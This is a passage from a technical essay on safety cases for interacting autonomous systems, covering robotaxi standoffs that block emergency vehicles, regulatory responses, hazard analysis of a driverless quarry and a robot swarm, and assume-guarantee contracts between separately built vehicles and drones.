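| Loss | Physical injury in ISO 26262 (as "harm"); UL 4600 adds damage to property, animals and the environment | Also includes damage to the system itself and negative effects on society |
| Risk | Probability of harm or loss, combined with its severity | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with its importance to the people affected |
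| Safety constraint | No core term of this kind | A limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on other aspects of the system |
| Acceptable | In UL 4600, good enough to achieve the overall item risk set in the safety case | Meets all safety constraints, as the safety case shows |
| Safety case | In UL 4600, an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment | An argument that the system meets a comprehensive set of safety constraints, with no limit to a defined environment |

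ISO 26262, UL 4600 and the proposal differ on how to treat two robotaxis that block a street with an ambulance behind them. An ISO 26262 analyst can give the standoff a severity of zero. Under UL 4600, it counts if the delay leads to an injury. Under the proposal, the blocked street is itself a loss, and a note to the definition makes blame irrelevant, so neither company could leave the standoff out of its total by arguing that the other car should have moved.

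The shift from risk to constraints matters more than the longer list of losses. Koopman and Widen imagine a technology that halves road deaths overall but doubles pedestrian deaths. Adding up the risks would favour this technology even though many people would reject it, but a constraint can rule it out. Besides the rule about avoiding a road where another robotaxi is stuck, they suggest that a robotaxi must pull out of the travel lanes when a fire engine with active lights and sirens is near, whatever collision risk its software calculates.

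Koopman and Widen argue that companies which care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest reading of a definition, even if a sensible engineer would already count a blocked ambulance as a hazard under the existing terms. The standoff supports their argument, because an analyst who wants to exclude it can nearly always find a respectable reason.

A harder problem is that constraints on single vehicles are local rules, and local rules caused the standoff. If ten robotaxis all pull out of the travel lanes for the same fire engine and there is kerb space for only six, each obeys the constraint as far as it can and the street is still blocked. Someone has to check the combined effect of the constraints. The new definitions allow for patterns of losses and for losses that occur together, so the result would belong in the safety case, but they don't specify who should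 do the check. The proposal also gives a large role to "stakeholders" without a procedure for choosing among them. Its examples of safety concerns extend to robotaxis drawing passengers away from safer public transport, so a developer might reasonably ask which concerns are out of scope.

### The American regulator's letter

The pattern spread beyond San Francisco. On 8 July 2026, Jonathan Morrison, the head of the US road safety agency, wrote to all developers of driverless systems. His letter, NHTSA (2026), describes "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders" over the preceding months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Morrison told the developers to concentrate their resources on the problem and announced meetings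 by the end of the month to hear their solutions. He added that the agency could use its enforcement powers against developers who did not address significant safety concerns.

The letter doesn't give the number of incidents or name any company, but it answers an old objection that the San Francisco reports showed only early problems in one city. Morrison rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases", which makes it harder to justify leaving them out of a safety case.

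Morrison also calls the inability to detect and respond to such scenes a "functional insufficiency", the term from ISO 21448. The term fits a car that drives past flares into a fire scene. That car would fail the test even with no other automated vehicle nearby, so its error is not an interaction hazard. A car that notices the ambulance and stops, as designed, in the only free lane is different, because stopping there does harm only when the ambulance crew needs the lane. Two robotaxis that block each other in front of the ambulance may both have detected everything correctly, so a developer could fix every detection failure on his list and still have that problem.

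NHTSA asked each developer for solutions and did not mention a safety case. The agency can act on a pattern of incidents without one. Koopman and Widen describe an earlier recall of a driver-assistance system after at least 14 crashes with emergency vehicles. That recall was based on the pattern of crashes, not on a reproducible defect. This approach helps with interaction hazards, which are hard to reproduce with one car on a test track. But it works only after incidents have happened, and NHTSA addresses recalls to a manufacturer. If the pattern exists only between two companies' cars, the agency would first have to decide whose product is defective.

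### Who has to argue for the traffic as a whole?

None of the legal texts and proposals below clearly gives anyone that duty, though a few come near it.

European type approval concentrates on the vehicle. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) compares UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, with Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, on fully automated vehicles. Both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline, and neither explicitly allows for a broader notion of safety. The EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the operational design domain and gives net accident statistics as an example. A standoff would appear in those statistics only if it involved a crash. The human baseline is also awkward, because human drivers have no record of getting stuck in front of robotaxis the way other robotaxis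 do.

The newer UN work on automated driving systems has a safety case section, and its drafters have debated traffic. A proposal published by GlobalAutoRegs would expand the phrase "no new behaviours or traffic flows" to include traffic density and types of "dynamic element", a term that covers other road users. It would also add "traffic behaviour" to a passage on traffic laws. Under this wording, a manufacturer might have to reconsider its safety case when a new kind of robotaxi appears. The case would still treat traffic only as a condition the car has to handle, without considering whether the car makes traffic worse.

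Federal rules in the United States are still being developed. When NHTSA released Morrison's letter, it also announced, in *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, that it had begun developing national competency standards for automated vehicles and drafting its first major safety guidance for their developers since 2017. A House discussion draft of the *SELF DRIVE Act* (2026) would add a section on automated driving systems to the federal law on vehicle safety standards. Its definitions also describe a vehicle and that vehicle's operational design domain. A competency standard could usefully include a test of how a car behaves when an oncoming car also waits, though testing one car against a fixed partner can't cover every pairing.

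California regulates autonomous vehicles through permits. In November 2025, its Department of Motor Vehicles expanded Waymo's approved operational design domain to include San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked the state's utilities commission to approve an updated passenger safety plan. Each approval concerns one company. The plan, as its name suggests, is about the people inside the car.

The most direct treatment of traffic is in recommendations that the engineering company HORIBA MIRA and its partners wrote for Britain's Department for Transport on how to approve low-speed automated vehicles, with faster ones also in mind. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) advises against a fixed list of technical rules because the technology is changing too quickly, and proposes that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Abridged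 Report* (2023) recommends that part of the case be specific to the place of deployment. It might include a review of the service's effect on traffic flows. Much of the testing should take place on the actual route, because even a small difference in a junction's layout can matter.

With such a review, the safety case would cover the narrow street with parked cars, and a regulator could compare reports from several operators. But each operator would still review the effect of its own service. If a second company started on the same route a year later, its review would have to include the first company's cars, and the first company's review would be out of date.

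## Groups built by one organisation: quarry vehicles and robot swarms

A quarry's owner can decide which vehicles work there, which server coordinates them and who may walk in, so the owner, or a supplier acting for it, can write the joint safety argument that no single robotaxi company can write for a public street. Researchers have studied one such site in detail, an electric quarry that Volvo Construction Equipment automated in a research project. Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat describe it in *Defining a Method to Perform Effective Hazard Analysis for a Directed SoS* as a directed system of systems, in which a central system coordinates the others.

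Eight driverless haulers carry crushed rock from a movable crusher to a fixed one. A server called Fleet Control sends each hauler its missions and manages the traffic. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader, and a site operator watches from a control room. A worker uses a handheld remote control to start a hauler in the morning or remove it for repair.

This handover is brief and routine, but the remote control, Fleet Control and the hauler must all reach matching states. If they don't, a hauler can move while connected to the wrong controller or to none. The emergency stops depend on the same connection. The site operator's button stops the haulers connected to Fleet Control, and the remote control's button stops only the hauler connected to it. A hauler that has disconnected from Fleet Control but not yet connected to the remote control may respond to neither button.

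### Guide words for messages

In *System of Systems Hazard Analysis Using HAZOP and FTA*, Ul Muram, Javed and Punnekkat applied HAZOP guide words to both the quarry's machines and the messages that pass between them.

| Guide word | What goes wrong with the message | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Late | The wheel loader's position arrives later than expected | A hauler gets too close to another machine |
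| No | The loader's position never reaches the hauler | The same, or an injury or an unfinished mission |
| More | The site management system receives one message twice | A hauler gets too close to machines or people |
| Less | The hauler receives only part of its mission | It enters an area where people are working |
| Other than | A mission goes to the wrong hauler | It enters such an area, damages a machine or injures somebody |

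Their full list also covers messages that arrive early or in the wrong order, and messages whose sender and receiver are swapped.

The guide words are better than some of the remedies. Ul Muram and colleagues say a mission could be sent to the wrong hauler because a person gives the wrong command or because the site management system fails to detect the command. They recommend an efficient networking protocol, which might help with the second cause but would still deliver a wrong command. It would make more sense to show the operator which hauler is about to move and ask for confirmation.

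In *How to Analyze the Safety of Concepts for a System-of-Systems?*, Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat analysed the handover while it was still a design. In one version, the remote control sends its request to Fleet Control, which releases the hauler. In the other, the remote control contacts the hauler, which requests its own release from Fleet Control. They drew both versions as sequence diagrams, which show the sender and receiver of each message, and used a short Python program to turn the diagrams into tables. They then listed the ways each machine could fail and applied guide words to each message.

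Applying "other than" to the message that connects the remote control to a hauler identifies a failure in which interference or a flipped bit changes the hauler's number. The worker then operates the remote control and a different hauler moves. On a scale of 1 to 10, Baumgart and colleagues rate the severity 9 where people may be working on machines nearby. They rate it 6 if the hauler is on a charger, because driving off damages the charger and halts production. They added a location column to the table because the same failure can have such different consequences.

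The version in which the remote control contacts the hauler needs fewer messages, but a fault in a hauler could make it request its own release when nobody wants it released. Both versions have the gap in which a hauler belongs to neither controller. Baumgart and colleagues acknowledge that the method's sequence diagrams don't record which mode each machine is in, and that a wrong message is hard to trace if it passes through several machines before it does harm.

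*A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems*, by Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat, applies guide words to the whole site as well as to interactions between machines and to single machines. At site level, "more" can mean more machines than the site was meant to have. This can uncover an interaction hazard, because too many machines can be dangerous even if each one works properly. The researchers warn that a safety argument reused from another quarry may miss hazards. Extra machines, new routes, a moved loading point or a software update may also require another look at the argument, they warn, although a quarry owner at least hears about these changes beforehand.

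### Fault trees that cross machine boundaries

Ul Muram and colleagues used the HAZOP results to build fault trees for three accidents: injury to a person, damage to a machine and failure of a mission. A fault tree works backwards from an accident to its causes, whereas HAZOP works forwards from a deviation to its consequences.

In the injury tree, a hauler may enter a restricted area because of a communication failure, and one possible cause of that failure is that the wheel loader has sent no position. The tree therefore shows the loader's fault as a cause of an injury that the hauler inflicts. A tree for the hauler alone would probably show that fault only as bad input.

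The machines also share a wireless network, which matters if somebody adds probabilities to the tree. Ul Muram and colleagues did not, so the figures here are invented. Suppose two separate stop commands each fail once in 1,000 attempts. If the failures are independent, both commands fail together once in a million attempts. If both use a network that is down for one attempt in 10,000, they fail together at least once in 10,000 attempts, which is 100 times as often.

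Ul Muram and colleagues conclude that all three kinds of accident come from communication or component failures. Their method partly determines this conclusion, because nearly all the entries in their trees are failures, human errors or bad conditions. The injury tree lists "deadlock" as one of the hauler's software failures, so it would not cover a deadlock in which two haulers correctly wait for each other.

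### STPA and the mismatched hauler

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method that the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed for accidents in which nothing need have failed. Analysts who use it look for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that would be dangerous to give, or to leave out, in some situation. They proceed in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
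2. Draw the control structure, which shows who commands whom.
3. For each command, check whether it would be hazardous to omit it, to give it, to give it too early, too late or out of order, or to apply it for too short or too long a time.
4. Work out why each unsafe control action might occur.

*A State-based Extension to STPA for Safety-Critical System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat) applies these steps to the handover. The worker requests control of the hauler, and Fleet Control grants or rejects the request. To grant it, Fleet Control sends the hauler an "approve checkout" message, and the hauler switches to remote mode. When the worker gives control back, Fleet Control sends a "take control back" message.

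They found 15 unsafe control actions. For example, if "approve checkout" reaches a hauler during normal work, the hauler switches to remote mode with no remote control connected and may keep moving. A software fault in Fleet Control or a transmission error could cause this. They judged that failing to receive the message would be harmless.

The researchers then built a model out of Petri nets to find what STPA had missed. A Petri net is a diagram in which circles represent states, tokens mark the current states, and rectangles called transitions move the tokens. The researchers drew one net for each machine, connected the nets and simulated them. In one result, the simulation locked up with the hauler in autonomous mode and remote mode at once. A real hauler can't be in both, but the result exposed the problem that Fleet Control's record of a hauler's mode can differ from its actual mode.

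In their practical example, a worker hands back control by mistake and immediately requests it again, which could go wrong.

| Event | Fleet Control's record | Hauler's mode |
|---|---|---|
| The worker hands back control by mistake | Autonomous | Remote |
| Fleet Control sends "take control back", but the network delays it | Autonomous | Remote |
| The worker requests control again, and Fleet Control grants it | Remote | Remote |
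| "Approve checkout" arrives first and changes nothing | Remote | Remote |
| The delayed "take control back" arrives | Remote | Autonomous |

The worker now holds a remote control that the hauler ignores, and Fleet Control treats the hauler as somebody else's responsibility. Every message was legitimate and none was lost. If the design allows for delays that long, every machine also met its specification, so this is an interaction hazard. Baumgart and colleagues suggest extra states, feedback for critical messages and safe states. Numbering the messages would also help, because the hauler could then discard an outdated command.

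Baumgart and colleagues argue that STPA can't find such cases because analysts examine one control action at a time. That seems a little harsh, since step 3 covers commands given out of order, and a careful analyst could well think of an outdated record in step 4. But none of the four steps tells the analyst to compare the states of two machines. In *1.2 Identifying hazardous system behaviour*, Baumgart and Punnekkat list three checks to add: whether the machines' states are consistent, whether seemingly correct messages can cause a deadlock, and whether the machines can reach their safe states. The last check would be useful on a street too, because a robotaxi can't reach the safe state "parked at the kerb" if other robotaxis have taken all the space.

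The results of STPA also depend on who does the analysis. Oscarsson, Stolz-Sundnes and colleagues (2016), in *Applying Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis in the Context of Cooperative Driving*, used it on a control module for a research car and a truck that were to enter a competition for cooperating vehicles. Starting from 7 hazards, they found 98 unsafe control actions in two workshops. They thought the method worked well overall, but step 4, the search for causes, was a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of another one. They write that the completeness of this step depended on the participants' expertise and imagination.

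Baumgart and colleagues had to adjust the combined Petri net until the normal handover worked, which may have introduced errors, and they found it hard to argue that the net was correct. They modelled one hauler with two modes. If Fleet Control records which of the two modes each hauler is in, one hauler and its record have four combinations, and eight haulers and their records have $4^8 = 65{,}536$. Every record matches its hauler's actual mode in only $2^8 = 256$ of these. A computer can easily search all 65,536 states, but a reviewer can't check them by eye, and real haulers have more than two modes.

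### Searching by simulation

If each of the eight haulers can deviate in the nine ways on Ul Muram and colleagues' list of guide words, there are 72 single deviations, 2,556 pairs and 59,640 sets of three. No workshop will discuss them all, but a computer can try many of them.

Alexander and Kelly developed a method called SimHAZAN for this kind of search. The analyst models each vehicle as a separate agent, makes some agents deviate and observes how this affects the whole group. Ul Muram and colleagues object that a person can hardly read or understand the output, because such simulations produce thousands or millions of logs, each with tens of thousands of entries.

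Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly (2006), in *System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning*, had already used machine learning to extract possible causes from simulations, because it is hard to know in advance which of a group's many measurable features matter for safety. Their case study was a military system of systems. In a simulated quarry, an algorithm might find that near-collisions are more common in runs where the loader's position data arrives late while two haulers are waiting to load. An engineer would still have to check whether the delay causes the near-collisions or merely accompanies them, and whether the simulated haulers behave enough like real ones.

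An analyst who simulates only deviations can miss the same hazards as a HAZOP team. Some runs should therefore contain no deviations, only ordinary network delays and workers who change their minds. The mismatched hauler could appear in one of these runs.

### AERoS: a safety case for a swarm

Each robot in a swarm reacts to what it senses nearby and to what its neighbours transmit, without a central server assigning missions. The group's behaviour emerges from these reactions. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama and Wilson, 2023) proposes a process for arguing that such emergent behaviour is safe. Its example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets in a public cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 attendees.

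AERoS has six stages and 17 activities. In the last activity of each stage, the developer fills in an argument pattern, which is a reusable template in Goal Structuring Notation. The six completed arguments together form the safety case.

| Stage | Main inputs | Activities | Main outputs | Subject of the argument pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System safety requirements; descriptions of the surroundings, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Define the scope | Safety requirements for the swarm | Scope |
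| 2 | Requirements from stage 1 | Write measurable requirements and validate them | Validated requirements with thresholds | Safety requirements |
| 3 | Requirements from stage 2 | Specify the data, the test environment and the metrics, then validate them | Data requirements, limits on what robots may know, test plan, log of assumptions | Data |
| 4 | Safety requirements, test environment, performance metrics | Create and test rules for the individual robots | The chosen algorithm, a development log, test results | Emergent behaviour |
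| 5 | The algorithm, safety requirements, verification scenarios | Verify the group's behaviour | Verification results and log | Verification |
| 6 | The verified algorithm, descriptions from stage 1, realistic scenarios | Install the algorithm on the real robots and test them | Log of expected gaps between test and reality, test results | Deployment |

The developer can return to an earlier stage whenever a problem appears. In the cloakroom, stage 1 starts from hazards such as a blocked critical path. Under the limits from stage 3, each robot can store up to 2 GB and share data only within 5 metres. In stage 4, the developer could meet a collision limit by capping each robot's speed or adding a camera. The final tests might take place in a closed storage area where the robots can't get in the way of the emergency services, and somebody must be able to shut down the entire swarm.

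This order suits interaction hazards because the developer writes down what the group must do before looking for rules for the individual robots. Altmann and colleagues call this group requirement the global specification $F^*$ in their account of emergence. A swarm has an owner who can write $F^*$, test the robots together and change their rules if the group fails.

### Thresholds for the cloakroom

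Abeywickrama and Wilson sort the requirements into four types.

| Type | Examples |
|---|---|
| Performance | A limit of 1 high-impact collision per day without faults, and 2 with faults |
| Adaptability | A limit of 10% of robots standing still outside the delivery site; every robot there moves at least once every 100 seconds |
| Human safety | Below 0.25 m/s within 3 metres of an attendee, and below 0.5 m/s within 2 metres of a trained worker; a limit of 5 robots asking a trained worker for help at once |
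| Environment | The swarm works with up to 4 boxes and robots per square metre |

For the first three types, the developer also has to cover normal operation, a tolerable level of faults, and the worst case. This is sensible because some robots in a large swarm will usually be broken. One requirement allows a 10% increase in stationary robots when half the robots have lost the motors on half their wheels.

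The adaptability requirements are the most useful for traffic. The limit on stationary robots applies to the whole swarm, so checking a single robot cannot verify it. The requirement to move "at least once every 100 seconds" is a liveness property with a time limit, and a robotaxi company would have to choose a time limit of this kind for a narrow gap. The requirement doesn't rule out livelock, because two robots that shuffle back and forth in front of each other, like the robotaxis in Austin, would satisfy it. A requirement to make progress towards a destination would rule out this behaviour.

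Some of the other thresholds look like placeholders. With the same motor faults, high-impact collisions are allowed to rise by only 0.1%. If the swarm normally has one such collision a day, this allows one extra collision in 1,000 days. A tester counting collisions would need more than 5 million simulated days with the faults, and as many without, to detect this difference with 95% confidence. Another requirement limits the swarm to 10 approaches within 2 metres of a person per 1,000 seconds, or 36 per hour. If each returned jacket needed one approach, 50 attendees would wait up to an hour and a half, and 10,000 would wait more than eleven days. To avoid such waits, the robots would have to leave the jackets at a collection point and retreat.

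For evidence, Abeywickrama and Wilson had one expert in safety-critical systems review the requirements, and they checked all but one of the requirements in a 3D simulation of their 4-by-4-metre laboratory. The exception was the requirement that people carry devices so that the robots can locate them. These checks help to establish whether the requirements are sensible and feasible, but they do not show that a swarm meets them at a crowded event. The paper includes no results from a real cloakroom, and the researchers leave a full worked example of the process to future work.

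They recommend choosing a verification method to suit each requirement. Faulty wheels are hard to describe in a formal model, so physical tests or simulations suit them better. For stationary robots, they suggest a probabilistic model of the robots' states, which a developer can use to calculate how long a robot is likely to stay in a given state.

### What the York methods cover

AERoS adapts AMLAS, the University of York's guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems. AMLAS covers components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. It has six stages, with safety work running alongside development. Abeywickrama and Wilson kept this structure but treated interaction, not learning, as the source of complexity. The data stage therefore also covers communication between robots. In the next stage, developers can write the robots' rules by hand, borrow them from nature or evolve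 them by computer instead of training a model. AERoS doesn't cover robots that continue to learn individually, and it suggests using AMLAS for those.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out York's method for a complete autonomous system. SACE covers one system and treats other agents, including other autonomous systems, as part of its environment. The developer breaks each scenario into steps and finds the points where the system must decide what to do. At each point, the developer considers combinations of what is really there, what the system has registered, and the available options.

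Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a robot with an object in its path. If the robot keeps going, it may hit the object. If it stops and waits, they note a "possible obstruction hazard", which an engineer would not usually record under ISO 26262. At the narrow gap, the analyst could enter "the oncoming car will wait" as the real situation, "the oncoming car will go first" as the registered one, and "wait" as the option. Both cars would then wait and block the street, so an analyst can find the standoff with SACE while studying only one car.

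The analyst fixes the real situation before the car makes its decision, so the table can't show how two cars keep reacting to each other. Hawkins and colleagues explicitly exclude the additional problems of several collaborating systems and safety work after deployment. A quarry owner might get around the first exclusion by treating Fleet Control and all the haulers as one autonomous system, with each hauler as a subsystem. Two robotaxi companies would have to agree to do the same.

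### Groups of language-model agents

A company can also run a group of language-model agents, which are programs that use a large language model to plan and carry out tasks. Like the quarry owner, the company can choose every member and record every message. In *Challenges in Safety Mitigation and Assurance of Multi-agent Complex Systems*, Faulkner and Nicholson (2023) asked how to assure several interacting software agents, but recent safety-case work offers little specific to their interactions. The AI safety case that Feakins and colleagues criticised in 2026 concerned a single system, and the SACE edition of July 2026 still excludes collaborating systems. Neither SACE nor AERoS includes a worked case for language-model agents.

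Parts of the quarry analysis should still apply. An agent that hands back a task and immediately reclaims it could leave two agents changing the same file, or none, much as the worker's mistake left a hauler without a controller. The guide words "late", "no" and "more" apply to messages between agents without much change. "Incorrect" is harder to apply, because a message in ordinary language can be wrong in far more ways than a hauler's number. The cloakroom's limit on how many robots may ask a person for help at once would also be easy to adopt, provided the company decides what waiting agents should do.

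## Dividing the argument between separately built systems

Two robotaxi companies are unlikely to write a joint safety argument the way a quarry owner can, but each could write its own part and rely on a few stated promises from the other. An assume-guarantee contract is a promise about one system's behaviour that holds only while stated assumptions about the others hold. For example, one company might promise that its car keeps a 30-metre gap as long as the car in front never brakes harder than 6 m/s².

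The idea came into certification from computer science, where people use it to prove programs correct. When *Modular Certification* (Rushby, 2001) proposed it for aircraft software, authorities certified aeroplanes as a whole and had no established way to certify a software component separately. Later designs for safety cases differ mainly in when somebody checks that the promises fit together. The check can happen on paper, when two machines connect, or when a vehicle enters a controlled area.

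### Modules in Goal Structuring Notation

GSN lets an author split an argument into modules. Each module has an interface that lists the goals other modules may cite, the goals that need support from outside, and the context and assumptions that apply to them. To rely on a claim from another module, the author repeats it as an "away goal" labelled with that module's name. If the author doesn't yet know where the support for a goal will come from, they can use a "contract module" to connect the two later.

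Suppose company A's case relies on the claim "an oncoming robotaxi clears a narrow gap within 20 seconds". Company B publishes the goal "our car clears a narrow gap within 20 seconds", with the context "in daylight". Whoever writes the contract has to match the goals, check that their contexts agree, confirm that each cited element exists, and decide whether the support is sufficient. If A's cars also run at night, the contexts don't agree and the contract is invalid, however good B's daytime evidence is. In a similar example from SCSC, a goal has to hold seven days a week but the supporting argument covers only Monday to Friday.

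With a contract module, A can later replace B's claim with one from company C without rewriting its own case. B can also keep its test results and the structure of its argument secret, but it can't hide its assumptions, because the interface has to include all the context that applies to a published goal. If B's claim depends on the other road user going first, A will see that, and the companies will discover the standoff before any cars meet, which would be reason enough to exchange interfaces.

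Updates are harder to manage. If every module cites the others at a fixed version, revising one forces the others to change, and when modules support each other, the chain of revisions can lead back to the first. SCSC suggest an overarching document that lists which versions belong together, but somebody has to maintain it. ASCOS, a European project on aviation safety and certification, divided its safety argument along organisational lines and introduced an "argument architect" to help manage the argument and the contracts, but competing robotaxi companies have nobody in that role.

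### Certificates that machines compare

A farmer may connect a baler from one manufacturer to a tractor from another. The baler can then control the tractor's speed and steering through a standard data connection. Manufacturers have dealt with this by analysing particular pairs, which becomes impractical as the number of products grows. With 50 tractors and 50 implements, there are 2,500 pairs but only 100 machines.

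Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates (ConSerts) for separately built systems. Safety experts check each machine's argument during development and issue a certificate that a computer can read. It contains several possible guarantees, ranked from best to worst. Each guarantee depends on "demands", which are safety properties that other machines must guarantee, and on "runtime evidence", which the machine collects itself.

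The danger with a baler is that the tractor starts moving by itself while somebody is standing nearby. Agricultural machines have performance levels that play the same role as ASILs. Let $D_d$ mean that the tractor guarantees protection against this at level d, $D_c$ that it guarantees the lower level c, and $R$ that a position check places the machines far from any houses. A simplified certificate for the baler could then be

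$$G_1 = D_d, \qquad G_2 = D_c \wedge R, \qquad G_3 = \text{true}$$

$G_1$ permits full automation anywhere, and $G_2$ permits it only away from houses. $G_3$ is always available but permits very little. For instance, it rules out automatic steering and automatic starts from a standstill. When the farmer connects the machines, the computers start with those that require nothing from others and work up to the baling application, which takes the best guarantee whose conditions are true.

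The same approach could help vehicles that cooperate on the road. Schneider et al. mention that sensor failures, changes in a partner's capabilities and changes in road friction make it difficult to certify a system during development without sacrificing performance. A truck could keep a short gap while the truck ahead guarantees a certain braking limit, and switch to a longer gap when rain invalidates that guarantee.

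But the baler and tractor, unlike two robotaxis, can stand still during the check and have manufacturers who know in advance how the machines will work together. The industry also has to agree on a common vocabulary for the guarantees. In the baler example, the manufacturers are assumed to have agreed that whoever supplies the baling application is responsible for the whole combination.

The order of evaluation also causes difficulty at a narrow gap, because evaluation has to start with a machine that demands nothing from the others. If each robotaxi's guarantee to drive on demands a guarantee from the other car, neither car can be evaluated first. The cars would have to fall back on guarantees without demands, and if the fallback is to wait, the check reproduces the standoff.

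### An airspace with entry conditions

A machine may not do what its certificate says it should. *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Urban Environments* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2018) proposes also checking during operation whether machines do what was promised. The paper covers small drones that fly in a controlled city airspace and belong to many different operators, some with no training in safety engineering.

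The airspace has its own safety case, which contains assumptions about the drones. Each drone has a partial safety case with a claim matching each assumption. Tags in the airspace case determine how each match is checked.

| Tag | Who checks it, and when | Illustrative assumption |
|---|---|---|
| @entry | The airspace system, once, when the drone enters | The battery holds enough charge for the planned flight |
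| @monitor | The airspace system, continuously or on demand | The drone reports its position |
| @usac | The drone's developer argues it in the drone's case before entry | The drone can detect and avoid an obstacle |

The third tag is for properties that simple measurements can't settle, perhaps because different drones achieve the same result with different technology. The airspace system doesn't analyse these arguments automatically, but they are on file, and an investigator can use them to hold the operator to account after an accident.

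The airspace system also keeps a reputation score for each drone. If a drone repeatedly breaks its promise to report its position, the system can require other drones to keep a greater distance from it, order it to leave, or refuse it entry next time. This is sensible because it gives the other drones more room before the missing reports contribute to a collision.

Each drone's safety case provides guarantees for the airspace case to use and depends on none from the other drones. A hundred drones therefore need only a hundred sets of guarantees, although they form 4,950 pairs. The airspace case can then include an argument that drones meeting these guarantees stay apart. An analyst would have to examine that argument for interaction hazards, such as two drones that both hover while waiting for the same landing pad.

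Vierhauser and colleagues wrote an airspace case and representative drone cases for two emergency-response projects. They tested the monitoring and the reputation model in detailed simulations and with physical drones flown outdoors. The later journal version, *Interlocking Safety Cases for Unmanned Autonomous Systems in Shared Airspaces* (Vierhauser, Bayley and colleagues, 2019), concludes that interlocking cases can be effective for identifying, specifying and monitoring safety constraints on drones. The trials support that conclusion because they tested the whole mechanism and included real flights, but they are much weaker evidence about a busy commercial airspace. The research team wrote the cases on both sides, so the evaluation did not test whether competing operators would produce honest and compatible ones.

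### A case for every flight

Even a partial safety case is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who wants to take photographs. *A Family-Based Approach to Safety Cases for Controlled Airspaces* (Hunter, Gohar and colleagues, 2025) proposes generating the case automatically. It treats safety cases as a product family, whose members share most of their parts and differ in defined ways. The example model has 51 features, such as those describing the pilot, aircraft, mission, airspace and weather, which can combine into 288,202 valid variants. A general safety case has blanks for these features, and a request to fly supplies the values.

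They worked through two flights by pilots who could not show a certificate and enough flying hours. One pilot wanted to fly a DJI Mini 4 Pro for 16 minutes in gusts of 6 m/s. The manufacturer's limits are 34 minutes and 10 m/s, and the temperature, visibility and rain were also acceptable, so the case succeeded. The other pilot wanted to fly a DEERC D20, which costs about $50, for 5 minutes in gusts of 8 m/s. Its manual warns against flying in wind but gives no limit, so the researchers assumed one of 3 m/s. The gusts exceeded it, and the case failed. The airspace manager could refuse the flight or send the case to the pilot as advice.

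The family approach makes it practical to produce individual cases and gives the pilot a specific reason for a refusal. However, a certified pilot with enough hours needs only a short case about qualifications, which leaves the wind to the pilot's judgement. With such a pilot, the same D20 could enter in the same gusts. The automated tool was still future work in 2025, and the worked cases covered only pilots, weather and batteries. "Congested airspace" is one of the 51 features, but neither worked flight includes an argument about other drones, so two flights could both pass and still conflict.

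### When two promises depend on each other

Without an airspace manager between two vehicles, each vehicle's guarantee may assume the other's. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) note that such circular reasoning is a known source of unsoundness, meaning that it can "prove" false conclusions. GSN forbids any goal from supporting itself, directly or indirectly. This rule is stricter than necessary because some circular arguments are sound.

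Suppose two robotaxis, A and B, approach each other at 8 m/s on a street with room for only one car. They have agreed on a line halfway between them. Each promises not to cross the line as long as the other hasn't crossed it. The condition is reasonable because if B comes across, A may have to swerve past the line to avoid a crash. Each car can brake at 4 m/s², so it needs

$$\frac{v^2}{2a} = \frac{8^2}{2 \times 4} = 8 \text{ metres}$$

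to stop. If it checks its position ten times a second, it moves 0.8 metres between checks. It must therefore brake as soon as fewer than 8.8 metres remain before the line.

Let $A_n$ mean that car A has not crossed the line by step $n$, and $B_n$ the same for car B. The contracts are

$$B_n \Rightarrow A_{n+1}, \qquad A_n \Rightarrow B_{n+1}$$

Both cars start on their own side, so $A_0$ and $B_0$ are true. If $A_n$ and $B_n$ are true, the contracts make $A_{n+1}$ and $B_{n+1}$ true. By induction, neither car ever crosses, so they can't collide head-on.

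The proof works because each guarantee lasts one step longer than the assumption behind it. If the contracts stated only $B_n \Rightarrow A_n$ and $A_n \Rightarrow B_n$, both cars could cross at the same moment without breaking either contract, because each car's crossing would make the other's assumption false. *Conjoining Specifications* (Abadi and Lamport, 1995) sets out the general theory. It replaces the plain condition "if the assumption holds, the guarantee holds" with the stronger condition that the guarantee can become false only after the assumption has. As the paper explains, the plain condition would also let a system break its guarantee first and be excused if its environment broke the assumption later. The braking distance is the physical counterpart of the extra step, because a car can guarantee the next step only if it still has room to stop, whatever the other car does in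 the meantime.

The two robotaxis are now standing on either side of the line. Suppose each company adds a second promise, that its car will eventually move off provided that the other eventually does. Writing $M_A$ and $M_B$ for "A eventually moves" and "B eventually moves", the contracts are

$$M_B \Rightarrow M_A, \qquad M_A \Rightarrow M_B$$

If neither car ever moves, $M_A$ and $M_B$ are both false, so both implications are true. Both companies have therefore kept their contracts, even though the street stays blocked.

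Induction doesn't work here, because a car that hasn't moved yet may still move later, so there is no first moment at which either promise is broken. Abadi and Lamport call such violations "sins of omission". They illustrate the difference with two programs. One repeatedly copies the value of $d$ into $c$, the other copies $c$ into $d$, and both values start at 0. Each program keeps its value at 0 if the other does, and when they run together both values stay at 0. Each program's value would also eventually become 1 if the other's did, but when they run together neither value ever does.

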